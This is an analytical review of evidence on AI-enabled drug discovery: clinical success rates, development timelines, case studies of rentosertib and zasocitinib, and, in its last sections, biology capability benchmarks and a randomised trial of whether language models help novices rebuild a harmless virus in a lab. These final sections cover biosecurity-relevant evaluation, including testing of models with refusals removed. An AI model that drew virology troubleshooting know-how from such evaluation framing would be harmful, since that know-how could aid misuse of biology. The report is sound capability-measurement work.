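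Roland argues that the Phase II result supports the Phase I gain. If AI merely pushed drugs through Phase I that would fail later, the AI-enabled group should do worse in Phase II, and it did not. The logic is sound, but a small cohort cannot rule out such a drop. Suppose 100 ordinary drugs enter Phase I, 47 move on, and 28% of those succeed in Phase II. Suppose also that a group of AI companies starts with 100 drugs of the same quality but moves 80 on, because a company with only one or two drugs is reluctant to drop any. If the 33 extra drugs succeed half as often as the others, the Phase II rate falls only from 28% to 22%. An analyst would need more than 800 programmes in each group to detect that drop.

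Industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the previous year, as expected when AI-enabled drugs make up only about 1% of programmes. The IQVIA Institute lists "increased success rates among AI-driven programs" among its key findings, although the gain was in one phase at one kind of company.

### What counts as an AI-derived drug

*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, analysed the industry's AI-enabled drugs for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. It counted 117 drugs, the figure behind the earlier estimate that AI-enabled drugs make up about 1% of programmes. According to IntuitionLabs, the drugs came from 63 companies, and 60 of the drugs had completed Phase I but only eight had completed Phase II. These figures describe how far the drugs had got, not how many succeeded, so the 51% that had completed Phase I is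 not a success rate.

Jayatunga and colleagues had already counted ten drugs that had finished Phase II by the end of 2023. The number of drugs that have completed a phase cannot fall, so the two teams must have counted different drugs. Other totals also disagree. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of BCG's 75 drugs were still in trials in 2023. Medspark's tracker listed roughly two dozen AI-designed programmes in late 2023 and about seven times as many by early 2026. If the starting count was 67, the field grew about two and a half times.

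According to IntuitionLabs, neither the FDA's approval records nor the American trial registry shows whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so analysts rely on what companies say or on their own checks. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, notes that companies apply the "AI-discovered" label to anything from a drug whose starting molecule came from an AI search to one that AI shaped throughout. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) adds that the label can cover a drug whose chemists used a learned filter only late in the process. Investors reward companies for using AI, which gives companies a reason to use the label generously. BCG's earlier study, *AI Drug Discovery*, allowed for over-reporting by AI companies.

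The definition also affects what a success means, because each phase tests a different contribution from AI.

| AI's contribution | What a Phase I success says about AI | What a Phase II success says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a new target | Acting on the target is probably safe | The AI was probably right about the disease |
| Designing a molecule for a known target | The AI produced a safe molecule that the body handles well | The molecule works, but biologists chose the target |
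| Matching an existing drug to a new disease | Very little, because people have already taken the drug | The AI was probably right about the match |
| Choosing the disease or patients for a new drug | Little | The AI probably chose well |

Repurposed drugs inflate the Phase I success rate in particular, because earlier researchers have often already shown that people tolerate them. MedCity News gives the example of baricitinib, an Eli Lilly drug that the AI company BenevolentAI identified as a treatment for Covid-19. That discovery was useful, but it does not show whether AI can design a safe molecule.

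BCG's cohort probably contained many repurposed drugs. They made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020 and about 15% of it by 2023. The 24 drugs that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023 came disproportionately from the earlier years, so more than 15% of them were probably repurposed. If eight were repurposed and all eight passed, the success rate among the rest would be 13 out of 16, or 81%, with a confidence interval of about 54% to 96%. If 12 were repurposed and all passed, the rate would be nine out of 12, or 75%, with an interval of about 43% to 94%. In both hypothetical cases, the interval includes the historical rate of 65%, so the advantage without repurposed drugs could still look large but be too uncertain to distinguish from luck.

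IQVIA's cohort is better suited to judging AI-designed molecules because they make up the largest share of its programmes, but Roland gives only one Phase I rate for the whole cohort. Separate rates for each type of programme would be more informative, though the cohort is small and splitting it would make each rate less precise.

### Why AI-derived drugs might do better in Phase I

Even if the Phase I advantage is too large to be luck, it could have several causes, and only some of them involve AI being good at biology or chemistry.

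The explanation most favourable to AI is that it produces better molecules. Many drugs fail in Phase I because they are toxic, or because the body absorbs too little of them or clears them too fast. Chemists have long used models to predict these problems, and newer systems can weigh more properties at once across far more candidates. Jayatunga and colleagues suggest that AI may be especially good at designing or choosing molecules with suitable properties, so fewer fail. Stańczak and Niazi think the figures are consistent with better early optimisation but do not prove that AI caused it.

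An analyst could test this explanation by looking at why drugs fail. If AI makes better molecules, it should reduce failures from toxicity and poor absorption but have little effect on failures from lack of money or a change of strategy. However, BCG's cohort had only three Phase I failures, far too few for such a breakdown. The analyst could also check whether the advantage is larger for drugs that AI designed than for drugs it only matched to a disease.

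Another possible explanation is that AI companies choose safer targets. Once one company has tested a drug against a target, others know roughly whether blocking that target harms people and what dose to try. If drugs for familiar targets passed Phase I 70% of the time and drugs for new targets 40%, an industry that split its work evenly between the two would have a Phase I success rate of 55%. A group of companies that put 90% of its work into familiar targets would reach 67%, even if its chemistry were no better.

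Jayatunga and colleagues accept that well-validated targets may have contributed to the success rate of AI-derived drugs. According to Singhera and colleagues, Bender and colleagues make the same objection. Bender's group argues that most AI programmes work with established biology and chemistry, which makes safety and absorption problems less likely but does not guarantee a benefit to patients. The published data are not enough to measure the effect of target choice. BCG's earlier study of 24 AI-native companies had detailed target information for only about a quarter of programmes.

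Proven targets should also raise success rates in Phase II, where neither BCG nor IQVIA found a clear gain. If AI companies did choose such targets, an average Phase II rate would be disappointing, because their drugs should have done better. But a target can be familiar and safe without being proven to matter in the disease a company has chosen. Drugs against targets of that kind would do well in Phase I and about average in Phase II, as both studies found.

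PitchBook suggests that the Phase I gain may come from AI choosing better targets. This doesn't fit well with the purpose of Phase I, which mainly tests safety, because a better target should mainly raise the chance that a drug helps patients. Singhera and colleagues describe inClinico, a system trained on more than 55,000 trials to predict whether drugs would get from Phase II to Phase III. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, predictions based on the target alone scored 0.84, compared with 0.58 for those based on the trial design alone. If AI were choosing better targets, the benefit should therefore appear mostly in Phase II.

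Half of the AI pipeline in the BCG comparison consisted of cancer drugs. Singhera and colleagues report that only about 35% of cancer programmes passed Phase I from 2017 to 2025, and about 21% passed Phase II. A cohort with that many cancer drugs should do worse than the industry average, which makes its high Phase I rate more impressive.

However, cancer drugs may have made up less than half of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I, because cancer trials usually take longer. If the total number of AI-derived drugs grew by 60% a year, about 60% of the 75 had entered trials within the previous two years, so quick trials would be over-represented among those that had finished. Drugs outside cancer pass Phase I more often, so this would raise the measured success rate. The effect should shrink as the slower trials finish.

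Patient selection can have a similar effect in Phase II. Singhera and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 in which programmes that chose patients by a biological marker passed Phase II 46% of the time, against 28% for the others. The drugs may have differed in other ways, so the marker may not explain the whole gap. But the 18-point gap is almost twice the ten-point gain that would need hundreds of AI-derived drugs to detect. A cohort of AI-derived drugs with more trials that selected patients this way could therefore have a higher Phase II success rate even if AI had not produced better drugs.

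Companies may also leave failures out. Disclosure is voluntary and favours success, as Stańczak and Niazi point out, and a company that closes may take its pipeline off its website. Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short* reports that Recursion "quietly dropped" a drug for a rare disease, citing inconsistent potency and delays in starting a trial. At the time, the company still had no recorded clinical failures. A drug dropped before a trial starts never enters a Phase I success rate, whether or not AI designed it. These drugs therefore affect the comparison only if AI companies drop more of them at that stage than other companies do.

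Drugs that disappeared after entering trials would distort the rate more, but BCG's figures suggest there were few of them on its list. Of the 75 drugs BCG counted, eight were no longer in trials in 2023. It counted nine failures, three in Phase I and six in Phase II. The extra failure may have been a drug that failed in one disease and continued in another. If so, BCG had already counted most of the drugs that left trials as failures. Any large group of missing failures would have to be drugs missing from BCG's list, such as those of companies that had closed before the analysts looked.

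IQVIA compares AI-enabled programmes with those of similar small companies, which removes the effect of company size. It also checks each programme's use of AI, so generous labelling is less of a concern. But this checking may favour successful drugs, because a company is more likely to publish details of how it used AI when the drug is doing well. IQVIA could test for this by classifying each programme when its drug enters Phase I and following all the AI-enabled ones, including those whose developers go out of business.

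### What the rates would show about capability

If the Phase I advantage held up in a larger sample with matched targets and diseases, the best explanation would be that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can safely take. That would be a biological ability, because it involves predicting how a body will react to a substance that no one has taken before. In Paul's model, it would reduce the out-of-pocket cost per launch by only about 13%.

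Because of the lag, the evidence would also be about older systems. By Paul's estimates of how long each stage takes, a company whose drug finished Phase I by December 2023 must have chosen the molecule by about the middle of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. IQVIA's three-year window extends about two years later, but most of the drugs in it probably came from the same generation of tools. Neither success rate is much evidence of what the language models of 2026 can do.

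Average results in Phase II would mean that AI had not yet made companies better at choosing what to treat and how. Stańczak and Niazi interpret the figures this way, and even Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, acknowledged in its 2025 Nature Medicine paper that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others. There are too few data to establish a lack of progress, but enough to rule out the strongest claims. If AI-derived drugs succeeded in Phase II 80% of the time, ten drugs would produce four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

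Many of the drugs counted so far barely test AI's understanding of disease, because biologists chose their targets. A fairer test would follow only the drugs whose targets AI found. BenevolentAI's eczema drug, for instance, appears to have acted on its target as designed, but this did not help patients, according to MedCity News.

A comparison of Phase II success rates would not need hundreds of drugs if AI were very good at choosing targets. At the industry's 28% success rate, about eight of 30 drugs would pass Phase II, and the probability of 14 or more passing would be a little over 2%. If that many AI-enabled drugs passed, an analyst would still have to check whether the mix of diseases or the selection of patients explained the result. Too few AI-enabled drugs have completed Phase II to make this comparison yet.

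## Time to the clinic and the record of individual drugs

AI drug companies can report faster discovery years before they can report success rates, because a company knows how long a discovery project took as soon as it picks a molecule. Insilico Medicine has published unusually detailed figures. Between 2021 and 2024 the company chose 22 drug candidates, taking 12 to 18 months on average from the start of each project. *AI Meets IPF*, an account of one of its drugs by company scientists, gives the average as 13 months and the industry's usual time as 2.5 to 4 years.

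Insilico's chemists also make few molecules per project. The company reports 60 to 200, and Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* gives an average of about 70. Conventional projects often need hundreds, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

Finishing in 13 months instead of 2.5 to 4 years saves 17 to 35 months. In Paul's model, saving 33 months cut the cost per launch by only 5%. Making fewer molecules may matter more, since halving the cost of lead optimisation cut out-of-pocket spending by 8%.

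### When the clock starts and stops

Accounts differ on how quickly Insilico's rentosertib was developed. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, counted about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a drug candidate. *AI Meets IPF* gives 30 months from the start of the project to clinical testing. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives the same figure, but to the end of the first safety trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* says the drug reached Phase II in about 18 months.

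Insilico chose the molecule in February 2021, 18 months into the project, so the project began in about August 2019. Thirty months into the project was about February 2022, roughly when Phase I began. Phase II patients started enrolling in June 2023, almost four years after the project began. The 18-month figure for Phase II is therefore wrong by more than two years, probably because someone mistook the time taken to choose the molecule for the time taken to reach Phase II.

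The starting date is harder to check. A company can count from the day its software ranks targets, the day managers approve a project or the day its chemists make the first molecule. Insilico's timeline also excludes the years it spent building its software, though conventional companies similarly exclude the time spent building their compound libraries.

Setting rentosertib's dates beside Paul's estimates shows where the project saved time.

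| Stage | Paul's estimate (years) | Rentosertib (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project to chosen molecule | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Chosen molecule to Phase I | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Start of Phase I to start of Phase III | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Total | 9.5 | 7.1 |

Insilico saved time only before it chose the molecule. Safety studies took the usual year, and the trials ran a little slower than Paul's average. The last Phase II patient finished in August 2024, and the first Phase III patient got a dose in September 2026. In those 25 months the company had to publish its results, talk to regulators and prepare a larger trial.

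### Which projects the average includes

Insilico's average covers only projects that produced a candidate. If the company had also dropped ten projects after a year each, the average for its 22 successful projects would still be 13 months, but the company would have used about 18 months of project time per candidate.

Stopping the count at the end of 2024 also favours quick projects. A project that began in January 2023 or later is counted only if it finished within two years, so the counted projects from that period are all faster than the industry's 2.5 years. The bias shrinks as the company keeps counting, and it would be fairer to follow every project started in a given year.

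Insilico also reports that 100% of its candidates moved on to the studies that regulators require before human trials, but this means only that the company decided to begin those studies. In Paul's figures, 69% of drugs get through them. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), Insilico's stock-market filing of December 2025 listed more than 30 programmes, of which ten had permission to start human trials and seven were in active clinical development. Many of the rest were too new to have reached trials.

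Insilico supplied both figures in the speed comparison, and it benefits from a favorable result because it licenses its software to other drug companies. Its baseline of 2.5 to 4 years does not seem inflated, because Paul's 2010 estimate for the same steps is 4.5 years. However, ordinary chemistry may have sped up since 2010.

How long a project takes also depends on its target. One of Insilico Medicine's fastest projects took 12 months to produce a bowel-disease drug that blocks enzymes called PHDs, and other companies already sold PHD inhibitors for anaemia. Insilico's 30th candidate blocks PRMT5, a cancer target for which several companies already had similar drugs in trials. For a known target, researchers already have protein structures, laboratory tests and examples of molecules that bind to it. The industry's figure of 2.5 to 4 years presumably includes projects that had none of these.

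A fair test would compare Insilico's projects with conventional ones on the same targets, with similar budgets and contract laboratories. Without one, nobody can say how much of the saving is due to AI, though some of it probably is. Making 70 molecules instead of hundreds is what one would expect if software rejected poor designs before anyone made them. That is a real chemical ability, but it is an ability to predict laboratory results, not results in patients.

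### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Ren and colleagues put median survival without treatment at two to three years. The three approved drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. AI helped identify rentosertib's target and design the molecule, so the drug tests more of AI's biological ability than most AI-derived drugs do.

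The scientists searched for a target with PandaOmics, Insilico's software for ranking genes. They gave it measurements of gene activity and other molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from publications, grant applications and trial records. They restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that drug companies know how to block, and filtered for novelty and for proteins that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked first.

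People chose the disease, the data and the filters, and the software ranked the remaining targets. Cancer researchers had already worked on TNIK for years, and earlier studies had connected it to several of the signals that drive scarring. The software's contribution was to pick it as a target for treating IPF, which nobody had tried.

Insilico had tested its ranking method by training models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. This is a sensible way to keep a model from having seen the answer, but it rewards predicting which targets will interest the industry, and most of those fail in patients.

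To design the molecule, the scientists used Chemistry42, a program that generates chemical structures. They used crystal structures that other researchers had published to specify which pocket of TNIK the molecule should fill and which points in the pocket it should touch. Chemists then chose designs that were new and easy to make, and tested them. The early molecules bound tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly, they interfered with the enzymes that process other medicines, and they barely dissolved. A further round of optimisation produced rentosertib.

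In laboratory tests, rentosertib blocked TNIK more strongly than any other kinase in the panel. At somewhat higher concentrations, it also blocked several others, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals behind scarring. If the drug helps patients, some of the benefit could therefore come from blocking these other kinases. However, Ren and colleagues found that switching off the TNIK gene in lung cells caused changes similar to those the drug caused, which suggests that the drug's effects come at least partly from blocking TNIK. In mice with chemically scarred lungs, the drug worked about as well as nintedanib, one of the approved medicines.

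The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or to one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew which treatment each patient was getting. Safety was the main measure. The trial also tracked forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally falls as IPF gets worse.

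| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Patients with serious adverse events | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Change in lung capacity (ml) | −20.3 | Not given | Not given | +98.4 |
| 95% confidence interval (ml) | −116.1 to 75.6 | Not given | Not given | 10.9 to 185.9 |

A gain in lung capacity is striking in a disease where existing drugs only slow the loss. The gain with the highest single dose exceeded placebo by about 119 ml. Combining the two margins of error gives an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug has no effect. If the drug did nothing, one dose would beat placebo by at least this much about 4% of the time, and the best of three doses about 9% of the time.

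Measurement error matters with groups this small. Two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, had readings that differed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment. In a group of 17, one error of that size shifts the average by 35 ml, so Insilico's scientists also ran the analysis without those two patients. The company reports that larger doses brought larger gains in lung capacity, and that proteins linked to scarring fell in patients' blood as their lung capacity rose. Both findings make it less likely that the gains were due to chance. AJMC reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, though coughing improved at the highest single dose.

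The safety results are more mixed than Insilico described. Seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, against three of 17 on placebo. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The company called serious events rare, which is hard to reconcile with 16 of 71 patients having them, unless it left out events that doctors did not blame on the drug. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

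Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said the groups were small and that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) announced the next trial, a Phase III, in July, and Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in September. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese financial news story, 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, and the trial will also record how long patients go before their disease progresses.

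If the two groups are the same size and patients vary as much as they did in Phase IIa, the margin of error on the difference will shrink from about 130 ml to about 40 ml. The real margin will probably be wider, since patients diverge more over a year than over 12 weeks. At the earlier trial's pace of 71 patients in nine months at 22 sites, enrolment would take about 19 months. The last patient would finish in the spring of 2029, almost ten years after the project began.

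The phase IIa trial gives modest evidence that the 2019 software could pick a useful target from scattered data, but it can't show how often the software does so. Researchers would have to test drugs against many of its suggested targets in patients to find out, including the four kinases ranked below TNIK.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, is closer to approval, but its connection to AI is looser. According to IntuitionLabs, the drug came from work that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016 on TYK2, an enzyme that helps drive the immune attack on the skin. BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* reports that Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022.

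The main design method was free energy perturbation, which rests on physics and does not need to learn from past drugs. A chemist who has a molecule, A, wants to know whether a small change, giving molecule B, would make it bind more tightly. The computer simulates the atoms while gradually turning A into B, once inside the enzyme's pocket and once in water, and adds up the energy each transformation takes:

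ΔΔG = ΔG(A to B in the pocket) − ΔG(A to B in water)

A negative result means B binds more tightly. At body temperature, every 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold change in binding strength. With a good simulation, chemists can try many changes on a computer and make only the promising molecules. People still choose the starting molecule and the target, and judge which designs are worth making.

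Some news outlets called zasocitinib an AI-designed pill. Whether it is one depends on whether physics simulation counts as AI. AI played no part in finding its target, TYK2. IntuitionLabs describes TYK2 as already validated, which slightly overstates the evidence in 2016, when it was mostly genetic. Clinical proof came later, and in 2022 the FDA approved the first TYK2 inhibitor, Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib.

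Takeda tested zasocitinib against a placebo and an older pill, apremilast. AJMC (2025) reports that more than half of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and about 30% had completely clear skin. Takeda then tested zasocitinib directly against another older drug, deucravacitinib, in a double-blind trial of 606 people with moderate to severe psoriasis in eight countries (Takeda, 2026). After 16 weeks, 35% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on deucravacitinib, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

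If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 21-point gap is about seven points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Both drugs act on TYK2, so the gap must come from the molecules and their doses rather than the choice of target. Takeda says that zasocitinib is more than a million times more selective for TYK2 than for related enzymes in laboratory tests, and that it blocks TYK2 24 hours a day.

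This is among the cleanest evidence available that computational design can produce a drug that works better in patients, but it comes from a single pair of drugs. The company developing the second drug can also learn from the first one's weaknesses, whatever software it uses. The project was not especially quick, either. The FDA is giving the application a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, about 11 years after work began, compared with 13.5 years in Paul's model.

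### Programmes that stopped

The drug candidate DSP-1181 was once the standard example of AI's speed. The British company Exscientia designed it with the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 2020 the partners said that discovery had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. The software proposed and ranked molecules, while the partners' scientists chose the target, a serotonin receptor known to psychiatrists for decades, and made and tested the compounds.

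The drug was discovered quickly but never got beyond Phase I, and reviewers disagree about why. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its safety profile was favourable. Mao and Yan, in the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, describe an AI-discovered neuropsychiatric drug, apparently the same one, that was stopped in Phase I for safety reasons. A safety failure would count against the AI's chemistry, whereas a drug that was safe but not worth pursuing would point more to a problem with the target or the market.

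REC-994 involved a different skill, matching an old compound to a new disease. Researchers in the laboratory that gave rise to the American company Recursion were studying cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In human cells, they switched off a gene known to cause the disease, photographed the cells, and used image-analysis software to search about 2,100 known compounds for ones that made the sick cells look healthy again. The software compared the images, but people had already found the gene and built the cell model.

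Recursion's Phase II trial gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The trial met its safety goal, and lesions appeared to shrink on scans at the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm the shrinkage, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. The software may have judged the cell images correctly. The more likely problem was the assumption that if cells look healthy in a dish, the patient will be healthier. Scannell calls this weakness poor predictive validity.

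AI-chosen targets have failed too. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI and that never got past an early trial. Anyone who counts rentosertib as evidence that AI can find good targets should also count this drug as evidence against that claim.

Some drugs are hard to classify because they can be cited as either successes or failures. Recursion stopped developing REC-4881 for certain cancers in 2024, then reported good early results with it in 2025 for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that causes many growths in the bowel.

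### What a first approval would show

As of October 2026, IntuitionLabs found no drug discovered or designed by AI that had full FDA approval. If new uses that AI finds for existing drugs also count, the first approval came in 2022, when the FDA approved baricitinib for Covid-19. BenevolentAI had found that use for the drug, which was already on sale for arthritis.

A first approval would be weak evidence of AI's capability because so many AI-enabled drugs are in trials that one is very likely to succeed even if AI doesn't improve the odds. If each of the 117 counted so far had the ordinary 6.7% chance of approval, about eight would eventually be approved, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 3,000. Even if AI made drugs half as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one approval would be 98%. Some of the 117 have already failed, which lowers these figures, but not by enough to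 make a first approval surprising.

If zasocitinib is approved first, the approval will add little to what the trial against deucravacitinib has already shown. It will mean that regulators accept the data and that a drug designed largely by simulation can get through the whole development process. It will not show that AI can find the cause of a disease, because AI was not used for that here.

Approval of rentosertib would be stronger evidence, since software helped choose its target, but one success should shift a reasonable opinion only modestly. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that AI-chosen targets are ordinary, with Chancellor's 55% chance of passing Phase III, or better than ordinary, with a 75% chance. That person's probability that AI's targets are better would rise from 50% to 58% if rentosertib passed and fall to 36% if it failed.

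A success in IPF might be stronger evidence, because several drugs for the disease have failed in late trials over the past decade. If an ordinary drug had only a 25% chance in Phase III and a drug with a better target had 50%, a success would raise the same person's estimate that the drug has a better target from 50% to 67%. China's regulator would probably approve the drug first, since the Phase III trial runs only there, and that approval would not appear in the FDA's yearly count.

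The lack of approvals so far is equally weak evidence against AI. Rentosertib entered Phase I in about February 2022, and at the recent median of 9.3 years from Phase I to approval, a typical drug that started then would be approved in mid-2031.

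## Benchmarks and controlled uplift trials in biology

Rentosertib's Phase III results, due around 2029, will be evidence about software from 2019, whereas benchmarks and uplift trials let researchers test a new language model directly, often before its release. By late 2026 the leading models had outscored human experts on several biology benchmarks. The uplift trials are fewer and mostly older. In them, novices with AI did far better than novices without it on computer-based tasks, but only a little better, if at all, in a real laboratory.

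### How the benchmarks work

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a multiple-choice test with one right answer per question. Separate question sets cover figures from papers, DNA and protein sequences, written laboratory protocols, and planning DNA assembly. A model that guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to find on the web. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Experts other than the writer check each question.

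The scoring is strict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe a format in which each question lists between 4 and 10 statements. The model gets the point only if it marks every true statement and no false one, so guessing almost never works. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting a question with n statements right is:

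P(question right) = pⁿ

If a question has seven statements that must all be judged correctly, someone who judges 81% of statements correctly gets 23% of questions right, and someone who judges 93% correctly gets 60%. Those scores are close to what human experts and the best models of 2026, respectively, get on the VCT. A wide gap in scores can therefore come from a fairly small gap in knowledge.

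In an agentic benchmark, the model works on one long task with software tools instead of answering questions. Anthropic runs one with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, and describes it in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and capability report released with the model in September. The model receives RNA sequences, each with an experimental score, but no information about what the experiment measured. It has two hours of computing to predict the scores of other sequences and to design new ones to score as high as possible.

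Dyno measures the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the sequences in the right order and about 0 if it guesses, and judges the designs by the true score of the best one. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had two to three hours each. The data are unpublished, so a model is very unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

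### The newest scores

The next table compares the newest scores with human results. Most of the 2025 figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran that spring's leading models on their own. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic and from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers an OpenAI model.

| Benchmark | Human comparison | AI alone, 2025 | AI alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
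| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts: 22% | 48% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 58% (Claude Mythos 5.1), 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Experts: 33% | 49% | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Experts: 31% | 41% | Not given |
| LAB-Bench | Not given | 61% | Not given |
| Two long virology planning tasks | None | Not given | 81% and 87% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
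| RNA prediction and design | 57 specialists | Not given | Above the 90th percentile for prediction and the 75th for design (Claude Mythos 5.1) |

The VCT is close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer shows which of two strong models is better, even though the best models still get about 40% of its questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% in late 2025. Among later Anthropic models, Opus 5 scored 55%, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Differences of three or four points therefore mean very little. The remaining errors may come from hard questions or from questions with disputable official answers, and the total score doesn't separate the two.

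The VCT stopped being a useful comparison with people earlier. Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model from early 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The two long planning tasks also leave little room for higher scores. Anthropic treats a score above 80% as notable, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded that on both. Nobody has published a human score for them, so a score of 87% is hard to interpret.

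The RNA test has stayed useful longer because it has no fixed set of right answers. But its original measures did not separate recent models well, so Anthropic now also reports two narrower ones, accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the quality of the typical design. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best of the 57 people on prediction.

Another of the tests with Dyno is closer to drug research. Gene therapies often use the shell of a harmless virus to carry DNA into cells, and the model has to predict which of 1,000 altered shells will assemble properly. Without training data or specialised software, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple use of ESM-2, an AI model trained only on protein sequences. This is notable for a general language model, though nobody has measured how well people do on the task.

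All of LAB-Bench's questions are online, and a few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study came across them while searching. A model's training data may include them, so a high score today would be hard to interpret.

A benchmark may also fail to measure what its name suggests. Anthropic plans to drop an automated test of DNA design because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. The grader can reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work.

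Refusals, by contrast, make scores too low. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. A model that could answer 60% of questions correctly but refuses 35% of all questions at random would score only 39%. Testers therefore often use versions from which the developer has removed the refusals. These are better for measuring ability but differ from the ones the public uses.

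Outsiders often cannot check the figures companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison, applies a reporting checklist called STREAM to three developers' reports from that spring. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, even counting partial credit, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

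In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn companies' different definitions of a dangerous model into common numerical limits. They looked for indicators that still separate current models, that independent groups have confirmed, and that bear directly on the risk. They found a usable indicator for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to set a number. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) does reasonably well on independent confirmation, since SecureBio and Anthropic get similar scores for models of similar strength, but it does a poor job of separating current models or measuring the risk directly.

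### A randomised trial in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest trial of whether language models help beginners in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience in laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

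For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone through five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used a harmless virus. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received goals but no instructions or teaching. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from, and the team had registered its main measure in advance.

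That measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about 2.6. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

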